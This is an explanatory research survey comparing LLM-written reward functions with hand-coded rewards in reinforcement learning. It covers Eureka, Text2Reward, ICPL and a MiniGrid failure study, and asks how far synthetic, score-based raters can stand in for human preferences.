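# LLM-written reward functions compared with hand-coded rewards, and what synthetic preferences show about learning from people

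## Rewards, scores and preferences: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent reads the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. Over millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The *reward function* computes the reward at each step, and the *policy*, now usually a neural network, chooses the action. Someone has to write the reward function before training, and it stays fixed while the policy is trained. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) to write reward functions as ordinary program code.

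A standard exercise is to make a simulated humanoid run. The humanoid in Isaac Gym, Nvidia's simulator for robot learning, has 21 driven joints. At every step the policy takes in 108 numbers (torso height, velocities, joint angles, forces) and outputs 21, one for each joint. At first these outputs are close to random and the humanoid falls over. What behavior should the reward function score highly if the aim is a fast run?

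In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave an LLM the task "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" and graded each trained policy by how much farther the figure got from one step to the next, which amounts to its forward speed. The engineers who built the environment trained their humanoid on other factors as well as speed.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Forward speed is a *benchmark score*: a number that grades a finished policy. The environment also ships with a hand-coded reward function for training, the *reference reward*. For this humanoid, *Isaac Gym* (2021) gives it as a sum of eight terms:

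$$R = R_{\text{progress}} + R_{\text{alive}} + R_{\text{upright}} + R_{\text{heading}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{act}} + R_{\text{dof}} + R_{\text{death}}$$

The progress term is speed towards a target, so the reference reward includes something very like the benchmark score. The alive term rewards each step on which the torso stays above a set height, the upright term rewards keeping the torso within about 22 degrees of vertical, and the heading term rewards facing the target. The reward also penalises large motor commands and falls.

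The *intended behaviour* is what the designer pictures when they hear "run". For most people, that includes alternating legs and an upright torso. Neither the reward nor the score captures all of it.

Papers use "ground truth" to mean different things. Ma and colleagues use "ground-truth reward" for the benchmark score, which may be sparse (zero almost everywhere) and hard to train on. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) mean the dense hand-coded reward, which gives a small amount of reward at every step. Sometimes the difference doesn't matter. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the usual reference reward is one point per step upright and the usual score is the time balanced, so the two are equivalent.

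With a humanoid, the reference reward can rank a policy that stands still above one that runs. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page documents a similar figure in another simulator, MuJoCo. By default, the reference reward there gives 5 points for every step on which the figure is still up and 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, minus small penalties for large actions and hard contacts. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a policy that stands still throughout collects about 5,000 points. Suppose another policy runs at 4 metres per second and falls after 300 steps, which ends the episode. It collects 10 points a step, or 3,000 in all, despite covering 18 metres. To match the standing policy's total in those 300 steps, it would have to run at about 9.3 metres per second, fast enough to cover 100 metres in under eleven seconds. The bonus for staying up is presumably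 there to get early training past the falling stage, not to judge finished policies, but it affects their ranking whenever an experimenter uses the reference reward to compare them.

The benchmark score can also fail to reflect the designer's intention. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos of running humanoids, and a large majority preferred the slower humanoid, which had the steadier gait. Scoring by forward speed ranks the faster one higher.

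*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, has the starkest case of a reference reward that is high for behavior its designer did not intend. In the HumanoidBench suite, the reference reward for walking and crawling multiplies posture terms by velocity and by a term for small effort. The researchers scripted one policy that hops along facing backwards and another that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the best learned policies, at least 75 percent of the mark.

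### The reward design problem

The distinction between what the agent collects and what the designer cares about is older than LLMs. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward from what they called fitness, and later work turned the distinction into an optimisation problem:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

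In the formula, the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ trains a policy in environment $M$ using a reward function $R$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all candidates. $F$ is the policy's benchmark score, which is averaged over runs because training involves chance. The best reward function $R^*$ is one whose trained policies get the highest average score. Singh and colleagues solved small cases by brute force. They put an agent in a simple world with hunger and thirst, trained it under every reward in a grid, and kept the reward whose agent gathered the most fitness over its lifetime.

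The score $F$ is often nonzero too rarely to work well as the training reward $R$. In one of the two-handed tasks that Ma and colleagues used, the score is 1 if a thrown object ends up within 0.03 units of its target and 0 otherwise. An unskilled policy gets 0 for nearly everything it tries, so the learning algorithm receives the same score for a near miss as for a dropped object. A reward that increases as the object gets closer to the target lets the algorithm learn from the difference.

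Speed does not have this defect, since it changes at every step. Still, an agent early in training can gain speed briefly by falling forward. A bonus for an upright torso rewards balance, which adds no speed in itself but is necessary for a sustained run. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) makes the general point that when an agent is limited in its ability to reach its goals, the designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. A reward $R$ that differs from $F$ helps only because the learner is limited, since training an unlimited learner on $F$ would lead directly to the best policy by $F$.

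$R^*$ therefore depends on the learner. A different reward may be best if the algorithm, its settings or the length of training changes. Ma and colleagues likewise observe that in practice the same reward can perform very differently when the settings change.

It also follows that the reference reward is only one member of $\mathcal{R}$, an expert's attempt at $R^*$ that may be poor. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 percent said the rewards they end up with are sub-optimal. So an LLM-written reward can score higher than the hand-coded one on $F$. The intended behaviour enters the formula only through $F$, to the extent that somebody managed to encode it there.

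### Learning from comparisons

If the intended behavior is hard to write down as a reward function, a designer can try to convey it through comparisons instead. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a rater watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network, the *learned reward model*, is trained to assign rewards that would explain these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. As the policy improves under the current reward model, the rater compares new clips, and the new answers are used to correct the model.

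The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the total reward in each clip. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}$$

where $\beta$ is what Lee and colleagues call the rationality constant. Say one clip of the humanoid totals 3 points and the other 2. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1/27.5 \approx 0.73$, so the rater picks the better clip about three times in four. With $\beta = 5$ the figure is 0.993. With $\beta = 0$ the rater tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows without bound the choice becomes certain however small the gap.

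Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, inferring rewards from the rater's choices. If the model gives the two clips totals of 3 and 2 and the rater chose the first, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater had chosen the second, the loss would be about 1.31 and the correction to the model would be larger. After enough comparisons, the model gives higher totals to the clips the rater chose, whatever those choices were based on.

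Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. If the humanoid never falls in two clips of equal length, the bonus of 5 points a step for staying up adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. Comparing such clips therefore gives no information about this bonus, even though it is the largest term in the Farama Foundation's reward and determines whether standing scores higher than running over a full episode.

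### How an LLM writes and revises a reward

LLM-written rewards are program code that a person can read and edit, whereas a learned reward model is a network fitted to labels. Preferences can still steer the process, but at a different stage, by helping to choose among finished candidate rewards. Most published systems follow much the same iterative process.

The LLM first receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code with the reference reward removed. It writes several reward functions, the *candidate rewards*. Some systems then check that the code runs, or that it scores stored successes above stored failures, because the next step, training, takes the most compute. A learning algorithm trains at least one policy under each remaining candidate. A judge assesses the resulting behaviour, the system keeps one or more of the best candidates,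 and the LLM gets a report and writes a new batch.

Candidate reward functions from the same batch can perform very differently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a run in which an LLM wrote eight reward functions for making a robot arm press a button, all of which passed the checks. After a million training steps each, the best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never succeeded. That spread would have been hard to predict from reading the code, which is why these systems train a policy with each candidate.

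Ma and colleagues had an LLM write a reward for a running humanoid and revise it in response to a person's comments. The person first wrote that the humanoid's gait looked like a "duck walk", with the legs alternating but the torso very low. The LLM doubled the weight on an upright torso, added a penalty for a low one and rewarded height. The next humanoid hopped on one foot. After another comment, the LLM added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back.

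*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback for agents, describes extensions of the idea to training on stored data and to rewards derived from video demonstrations. The systems that concern human preferences differ most in who or what acts as the judge.

The simplest way to judge policies is by the benchmark score itself. The system computes $F$ for each policy and keeps the best one, as Eureka does in its main experiments. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can instead use video frames to rate how much of the task the policy completed. This method needs no hand-coded score, but it can miss whatever the frames do not show, such as the force of a robot's grip. A person can also judge policies, either by typing comments, as with the duck walk, or by choosing between videos. Some systems turn many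 such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula or with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

Finally, a program can answer the questions in place of a person. A *synthetic rater* looks up a hand-coded score for each of two behaviours and reports which is better, with or without deliberate errors. An *oracle* is a synthetic rater that always reports the higher-scoring behaviour, which corresponds to $\beta \to \infty$ in the formula above. Researchers have used synthetic raters to test systems such as ICPL, which revises LLM-written rewards according to which behaviours a rater preferred.

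An oracle's answers are correct by construction, but only according to the score it looks up. Given the statue and the runner, an oracle that looks up the Farama Foundation's reward picks the statue, while one that looks up distance picks the runner. If an oracle ranks every candidate in a batch by $F$, its first choice is the same candidate that selecting directly by $F$ would produce. The LLM no longer receives the numbers, which may make its revisions worse, but the search still selects candidates by the benchmark score.

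### Why researchers simulate the rater

Researchers have good practical reasons to use synthetic preferences instead of human judgements. The experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comprised about 1,500 searches, most of which trained 40 policies. A person judging every policy would have had to watch tens of thousands of videos. When the paper's researchers wanted human judgements, two of them rated 257 clips.

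Speed matters as much as cost. Lee and colleagues call real human input prohibitive for a benchmark because it makes testing a new algorithm slow, whereas a program gives labels immediately. A program also gives the same labels every time, so a second laboratory can rerun an experiment and get the same ones. People are less consistent. In the rating study just mentioned, raters unknowingly scored some clips twice, and they gave the same task-completion score both times in 16 of 19 cases.

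Synthetic raters also let experimenters measure success exactly, because they know the score that produced the labels and can calculate how much of it the trained policy earns. Experiments with human raters have no such exact measure, since nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, if there is one. Lee and colleagues recognized that a flawless rater is unrealistic and added raters that make mistakes. The difficulty is that even those raters start from a hand-coded reward and then deviate from it, while a person may be judging something else from the start, such as whether the movement looks like running.

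So the experiments have to answer two separate questions. How close do policies trained with LLM-written rewards come to the benchmark scores of policies trained with hand-coded ones? And when a program supplied the preferences by looking up a score, in which respects was it an adequate substitute for a human rater?

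## Direct comparisons of LLM-written and hand-coded rewards

The most direct way to compare two reward functions is to train a policy on each with the same learning algorithm, then compare the policies' benchmark scores. Ma and colleagues did this in 2023 for 29 simulated robot tasks and reported that LLM-written rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of them. Later papers start from this result, but how much it shows depends on what counts as outperforming and how good the experts' rewards were.

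### How Eureka searches

Eureka follows the loop described in the previous section, using GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write the reward functions and the benchmark score to compare them. Each run has five rounds of 16 candidates, and from the second round on, every candidate is a revision of the previous round's best. Ma and colleagues did five separate runs per task and reported the best, so each reported reward was chosen from up to 400 candidates.

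Along with the winning code, the LLM receives a list of how each term of the reward changed during training. It also receives advice to rescale any term that is much larger than the others and to change any that stays constant. In one humanoid run, the reward was the sum of an exponential of forward speed and an exponential of torso height. The speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. In the next version, the LLM divided the speed by five before taking the exponential, scaled down the height in a similar way, and added a penalty for large motor commands. The humanoid's best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues gave the LLM only the benchmark score as feedback, the average result on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

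Eureka uses the benchmark score to pick each round's winner and includes it in the list it gives the LLM. The same score is also used to evaluate the final policy. This is reasonable if the designer wants to maximise that score, but it means that Eureka optimises a known score and can't be run in this form on a task without one.

### The human-normalised score

Nine of the 29 tasks came with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20, from a benchmark called Bidexterous Manipulation, need two robot hands, for example to throw and catch an object or to pour from a kettle. The Isaac Gym scores come in different units, so Ma and colleagues rescaled them:

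$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Method", "Human" and "Sparse" are the benchmark scores of policies trained on the LLM-written reward, the hand-coded reward and the benchmark score itself, respectively. If the three policies make a humanoid run at 6.5, 5 and 2 metres per second, in that order, the LLM-written reward gets (6.5 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1.5. This means that its improvement over training directly on the benchmark score was 1.5 times that of the hand-coded reward.

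The ratio can be misleadingly large when the hand-coded reward makes little difference. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, Ma and colleagues print a reward with a human-normalised score of 11.98. The benchmark score on this task is a success rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so the numerator cannot exceed 1 and the denominator is at most 1/11.98, or about 0.083. Training on the hand-coded reward therefore changed the success rate by at most about 8.3 percentage points compared with training on success alone. The denominator is an absolute value, so the change may have been for the worse.

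To keep such outliers from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. Averaging over all 29 tasks then gave the published improvement of 52 percent. Relative to the human level of 1, a win can add up to 2 but a loss can subtract at most 1. Three tasks with scores of 3, 0.75 and 0.75 would average 1.5, a 50 percent improvement, even though the hand-coded reward won two of the three.

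The 83 percent figure is easier to interpret, but it includes ties. Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded the hand-coded ones on 24 of 29 tasks, including all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. The advantage was statistically significant across the two-handed tasks taken together.

### Do the two kinds of reward resemble each other?

GPT-4 might have reproduced rewards it had seen in training. To check, Ma and colleagues computed the rewards that the LLM-written and hand-coded functions assigned to each step of a training run, then correlated the two series. Most of the correlations were weak, they tended to shrink as the tasks got harder, and a few were negative. Ma and colleagues suspect that hand-coded rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible, which leaves more room for LLM-written rewards to be both different and better.

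They also suggest that the negative cases reveal design principles that run counter to human intuition, but one such reward, for turning an object in a robot hand, seems to contain a mistake in its formula. The code describes orientations by quaternions, sets of four numbers in which a set and its negative stand for the same orientation. Yet its orientation term gives about 1.65 for a perfect match written one way and 1 for the same match written the other way, which is also what it gives for an object turned 180 degrees from the target. Training still worked, with a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45.

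A raw correlation can also understate how alike two rewards are. Some bonuses change the payments at each step without changing which policy is best, because the agent gains them by approaching a goal and pays them back by retreating. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a measure called EPIC distance, which removes such bonuses first and then converts the remaining correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

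$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

On ten robot-arm tasks, rewards from Eureka's method were at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference rewards, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. On these simpler tasks, then, the LLM's rewards closely resembled the hand-coded ones. Ma and colleagues used a different LLM and different tasks, so both findings can be right.

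LLM-written rewards that were closer to the hand-coded reference did not reliably score better on the benchmark. Across four search methods, the rank correlation between distance from the reference and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on four MuJoCo tasks. Any improvement from further rounds of search on the robot-arm tasks also didn't come from moving closer to the reference. Of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

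### Rewards written without a score

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward code from an instruction, a hand-written outline of the objects in the environment and a list of useful functions. In one variant, the prompt also included the expert-written reward for the most similar other task. If the code crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, which cut the error rate from 10 percent to nearly zero. It received no benchmark scores or other information about how the trained policies performed.

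The comparison covered 17 robot manipulation tasks from two suites, ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, with five random seeds (training runs that differ only by chance). On 13 of the 17, the LLM-written rewards gave similar or better success rates and learning speed than the experts' rewards. On four tasks they were better in at least one of these respects: policies succeeded more often at picking up a cube and opening a drawer, and learned faster to open a cabinet door and press a handle. One of the failures was stacking one cube on another, which requires the arm to reach, grasp, place and let go in order. No first attempt solved it reliably.

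This result is less dramatic than Eureka's but in one way more informative, because it comes close to comparing a single attempt by an LLM with a single finished reward by an expert. However, GPT-4 may have seen some of the reference rewards in training. Ma and colleagues note that both of their benchmarks were released around September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends, or later. But Meta-World dates from 2019, so its reference rewards could well have been in that data.

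### Later systems, same guide

Most successors have improved the search while still using the benchmark score to guide it. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree. The system picks one to revise, favouring those that scored well or led to others that did, those it has seldom tried, and those the LLM rates as promising. It includes the LLM's rating because early rewards on hard tasks may all score near zero, so their scores can't guide the search. The LLM then revises the chosen reward by changing its structure or weights, borrowing terms from high scorers, reasoning over the whole line of revisions, or writing something deliberately different. On 17 tasks from the two benchmarks that Eureka used, Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier LLM-based methods. Because this main result compares LLM methods with each other, it is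 more informative about how to search than about whether LLMs write better rewards than engineers.

Two systems from 2025, R\* and LaRes, also rank candidate rewards by benchmark score, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. R\* (not the optimal reward $R^*$) makes a quarter of each batch without calling the LLM, by splicing a term from one stored reward into another. LLM-written programs then compare stretches of behaviour, and R\* uses the Bradley–Terry formula to refit the numbers in each reward to those comparisons.

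LaRes trains a separate agent on each reward and lets all the agents learn from one shared pool of experience. If it beats a single agent trained on the hand-coded reward, the improvement could come from either the reward or the shared experience.

### What "better than human" means

The early comparisons gave hand-coded rewards one advantage, which was that the training settings had been tuned for them. For Eureka, Ma and colleagues used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with settings that the benchmarks' developers had chosen to make the hand-coded rewards work well. For Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues tuned the settings to get the best results from the expert rewards, then kept them fixed. Eureka could make up for this disadvantage because its search kept rewards that suited those settings. Text2Reward's result of 13 out of 17 is more impressive because it had no such search to compensate.

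The LLM had the advantage of many attempts. If each candidate independently had only a 5 percent chance of beating the hand-coded reward, the chance that at least one of the 80 candidates in a Eureka run would beat it is $1 - 0.95^{80}$, or about 98 percent. Real candidates aren't independent, since later rounds build on earlier winners, but that should only help the search. The search did find good rewards. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, so lucky training runs are unlikely to explain the wins. But the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an engineer does. On average, even the best rewards from Eureka's first round did worse than the hand-coded ones, and only later rounds overtook them.

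Some of the hand-coded rewards were also weak. Policies trained on the reference reward for pouring from a kettle succeeded 11 percent of the time. Its most important term, which rewards bringing the spout to the bucket, takes effect only once the fingers of each hand are within a combined distance of 0.7 of its handle. In the training record that Ma and colleagues print, the left hand's combined distance averaged 0.88, so the agent rarely received this reward. When Eureka revised the reference reward, success reached 91 percent. Ma and colleagues sensibly conclude from such cases that engineers tend to know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

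Other hand-coded rewards were designed for goals other than the one being measured. On a MuJoCo humanoid, Eureka's policy reached a forward speed of 7.68, 30 percent faster than the 5.92 reached with the hand-coded reward. But the reference reward for that kind of humanoid gives a lot of weight to staying upright, as the example of the motionless figure showed. An engineer who cared only about speed would presumably have written a different reward.

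Hand-coded rewards usually come from a search too, though a slower and less well documented one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports what researchers said when asked how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted weights or terms until their algorithm learned a satisfying policy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), the source of the survey figures in the previous section, studies this practice and identifies overfitting as one of its perils. An expert who keeps revising a reward until one algorithm learns well may end up with a reward that suits that algorithm and its settings but works badly for others.

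Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, give an example of a reward whose success depends on the learner. In one layout of the game Overcooked, a counter separates two simulated cooks, so one has to pass ingredients to the other, who puts them in the pot. The built-in reward gives 3 points for each ingredient to the cook who puts it in the pot. Who gets the points makes no difference to a learner that pools the team's rewards, but Urgun and Gungor's learner keeps them separate. The cook who passed the ingredients therefore received no points for doing so, and the pair never learned to cooperate. When the researchers split the same points equally between the cooks, the pair learned to cooperate.

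An LLM-written reward compared with the unsplit version would have looked far better than the hand-coded one because of a flaw that a person could fix by dividing by two. Urgun and Gungor used the split version as their hand-coded baseline, and rewards repaired by an LLM still earned a higher task return in this layout and in two other tasks. However, the LLM's search could use up to six full training runs per task and selected a reward by task return, while the hand-coded reward had no further search.

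### When LLM-written rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM-written rewards on tasks where success is rare and depends on doing things in order. Most of the tasks are in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. MiniGrid's own reward is sparse, so the researchers compared rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with hand-coded rewards whose bonuses had been carefully tuned. The table gives average success rates over ten seeds, in percent.

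| Task | Sparse reward only | One LLM attempt | LLM with diagnosis | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The average of 58.3 percent on DoorKey-8×8 combines results from rewards that worked and rewards that didn't. When Wang and colleagues trained on five LLM-written rewards with five seeds each, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success. Repeating the training with new seeds, as Xie and colleagues did, would reveal this variation only if the LLM also wrote a new reward each time.

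Two faults recurred. The first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward. Fifty such steps earn a full point, as much as MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The second fault was misuse of the environment's interface. Some reward functions mixed up the numbers that stand for actions, and others looked up undocumented information.

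To repair such faults, Wang and colleagues trained a policy for 500 episodes and ran simple checks on it. If the agent averaged more than 0.5 points but succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, the program warned the LLM that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both figures were below 0.1, it warned that the bonuses might be too small. The LLM could revise its reward up to three times before the full training run. Like Eureka, this repair process relied on the success rate.

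With only the raw numbers and a request for something better, the LLM reached 68.6 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. With the raw numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes, it reached 87.6 and 70.7 percent. A general warning therefore accounts for much of the diagnosis's apparent benefit, and the rest could be chance. Extra training also explains some of the gain. A single-attempt reward reached 54.8 percent on KeyCorridor, up from 31.2, when its policy trained for as many episodes as the repair process used in total.

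Better instructions and stronger models prevented many of the failures without any repair. Wang and colleagues put the list of common mistakes and a full description of the interface into the first prompt. In one attempt with this prompt, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91.1 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2 percent on KeyCorridor, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 99.5 and 62.7 percent. Refinement raised Opus 5 to 99.9 percent on both tasks, but across three models and two tasks, no gain from refinement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The low single-attempt figures in the table therefore reflect a small model with sparse instructions at least as much as a limit on what LLMs can do.

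### Where each kind of reward does well

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* opens by claiming that LLM-written rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones". Direct comparisons support this mainly for difficult manipulation tasks, when the search has access to the benchmark score and the hand-coded reward leaves a lot of room for improvement. Eureka's largest gains were on the two-handed tasks. KeyCorridor may be a similar case, since the hand-coded reward reached only 29 percent there, but the LLM's lead was unstable. A five-seed rerun of the repair process averaged 55.2 percent, well below the original 86.7 percent.

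On easy tasks, LLM-written and hand-coded rewards perform about equally well. For balancing a pole or a ball, even an older method in which the LLM only fills in templates came close to the hand-coded rewards. On DoorKey-5×5, the agent learns the task without any added reward. Text2Reward also reports similar results for the two kinds of reward on many ordinary robot-arm tasks. In Reacher, where a simple arm has to touch a target, a reward that Haiku wrote in a single attempt led to 77.0 percent success, compared with 75.4 percent for the hand-coded reward.

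LLM-written rewards are most likely to fall short when a task has several steps in a fixed order and the LLM gets only one attempt, as with cube stacking and DoorKey-8×8. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best with the sparse reward alone, but both the LLM and the human designer added to it. On some tasks, no reward worked. In BlockedUnlockPickup, for example, where a ball blocks the way to a locked door, the success rate never rose above 1 percent.

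Eureka did well on locomotion, but Wang and colleagues found no reliable gain from repairing rewards for two simulated runners. These tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero and falsely warned of bonus-collecting. The LLM responded by removing terms that had been helping. Correcting the checks stopped the false warnings but still brought no clear improvement. For the one-legged Hopper, the amount of training mattered more than the reward. With the environment's default reward, lengthening training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes raised the average return from 453 to 882, while none of the LLM-written or hand-coded alternatives got past 525.

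## Experiments in which a score stands in for the human rater

Many tasks have no benchmark score for a search like Eureka to use, but a person can often watch videos of two policies and say which did better. In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) is a search method for such tasks. A rater picks the best and worst policy in each batch, and the LLM writes new rewards in response. "In-context" means that the LLM's weights never change, so it can learn about the rater only from its prompt.

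Most of the evidence for ICPL comes from experiments with no human rater. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a program choose among policies by looking up their benchmark scores. They report that ICPL achieved more with 49 comparisons than older preference-based methods did with 15,000. They also ran small trials with volunteers.

### One round of ICPL

The LLM writes six reward functions from a one-sentence task description and the environment's source code, and replaces any that fail to run until all six work. PPO then trains one policy on each function, and the simulator renders a video of each trained policy. The rater picks the best of the six videos, then the worst.

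The next prompt contains the code of the two rewards behind those picks, labelled good and bad, with an instruction to build on the good one. For both, it lists the value of every reward term at regular points during training. It also gives the same record for the winners of earlier rounds, and a second LLM's description of how each winner's code differs from the previous winner's. Its advice on rescaling terms is much like Eureka's. The other four rewards are not used again.

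An earlier version of the paper, *Few-Shot In-Context Preference Learning Using Large Language Models* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), lists the winning reward function from each round of one run on the humanoid. The first gave a weight of 0.5 to speed, 0.25 to staying close to a target speed of 5, and 0.25 to small motor commands, and it scored 5.80. Over the next three rounds, the LLM raised the weight on speed to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the winners scored 6.11, 7.92 and 8.13. In the fifth round, it added a term for an upright torso, and the winner scored 8.23.

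It is hard to say how much of that rise came from better rewards. The speed term is exponential, so at a speed of 8 it is about 20 before weighting, while the other terms are at most 1. Small changes in the weights should therefore matter mainly early in training, when the humanoid is slow. Only one policy was trained on each reward, so some of the rise may also be luck.

### Where the 49 comparisons come from

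Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one video. Finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five round winners takes another four. With $K$ candidates in each of $N$ rounds, the total is

$$Q = N\big[(K-1)+(K-2)\big] + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1,$$

which gives 49 for $K = 6$ and $N = 5$. The rater has to watch only 30 different videos.

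A single run uses 49 comparisons. The scores that Yu and colleagues report are the best of five runs, which would take 245 comparisons, plus four more to choose the best result. The older methods also had five runs each, so counting all five doesn't change the ratio between the methods.

### What the program looks up

The program labels rewards using the sparse benchmark score. It takes the highest score each policy reached at any of ten checkpoints during training, then labels the reward with the highest of these scores good and the one with the lowest bad. The program makes no errors, and it also uses more information than a human rater, who sees only the finished policy. A reward can still score well if its policy did well halfway through training and then got worse.

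The prompt never includes the score's values or its formula, but for some tasks it contains very similar information. A reward for making the humanoid run will almost certainly include a speed term, and the prompt lists the values that term took during training. Since the LLM also has the code that computed them, it could work out roughly how fast the humanoid ran, which is what the benchmark score measures. This is legitimate, because a user with no benchmark score could provide the same record, but it gives the LLM more information than rankings alone. The problem is smaller for the two robot-hand tasks, where the score counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row.

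### The results

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward model on comparisons, using the nine Isaac Gym tasks from the Eureka experiments. PrefPPO, a method in Lee and colleagues' B-Pref benchmark, trains its policy with PPO. PEBBLE reuses stored experience and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF extends PEBBLE by adding pairs that the reward model can label with high confidence. Each method had budgets of 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 comparisons.

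Every method reached the maximum score on the two balancing tasks. The table shows the other seven tasks, with the best result from the three older methods at their smallest and largest budgets. "Open-loop" means that the LLM wrote 30 rewards without feedback and only the best one counted. Higher scores are better on every task, and those for Quadcopter and Anymal are negative because they measure errors.

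| Task | Best older method, 49 | Best older method, 15,000 | Open-loop | ICPL | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (distance from target) | −0.901 | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.0195 | −0.023 |
| Anymal (error in following commands) | −1.336 | −0.730 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Ant (forward speed) | 5.989 | 8.543 | 9.350 | 12.040 | 10.860 |
| Humanoid (forward speed) | 3.670 | 6.162 | 8.306 | 9.227 | 9.059 |
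| FrankaCabinet (success rate) | 0.045 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ShadowHand (successes in a row) | 0.263 | 0.320 | 9.476 | 13.231 | 11.532 |
| AllegroHand (successes in a row) | 0.200 | 0.276 | 23.876 | 25.030 | 25.250 |

ICPL did better than the older methods on all seven tasks, even when those methods had about 300 times as many comparisons. Yu and colleagues more cautiously describe the reduction in comparisons as at least thirtyfold. A ratio may be the wrong measure, because more comparisons often didn't help the older methods. PEBBLE's score on Ant fell from 9.364 with 1,500 comparisons to 8.543 with 15,000. On ShadowHand, no older method scored above 0.32 with any number of comparisons, so something other than a shortage of comparisons must have held them back.

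### "Competitive with ground truth"

Yu and colleagues also describe ICPL as competitive with methods that use ground-truth rewards. They compared it with one such method, Eureka, which they adjusted to produce six working candidates per round, as ICPL does. ICPL scored higher on four of the seven tasks, Eureka scored higher on two, and they tied on FrankaCabinet. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On Ant, for example, ICPL led by 1.18, while the standard deviation across runs was 1.69 for ICPL and 0.85 for Eureka.

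An oracle that looks up the benchmark score picks the same winner as Eureka would, so ICPL and Eureka differ only in what the LLM reads afterwards. Eureka's prompt includes the score, while ICPL's includes a bad example and more history. Their similar results suggest that the LLM can work without the score if the picks are correct and the LLM can see how each term of the reward changed.

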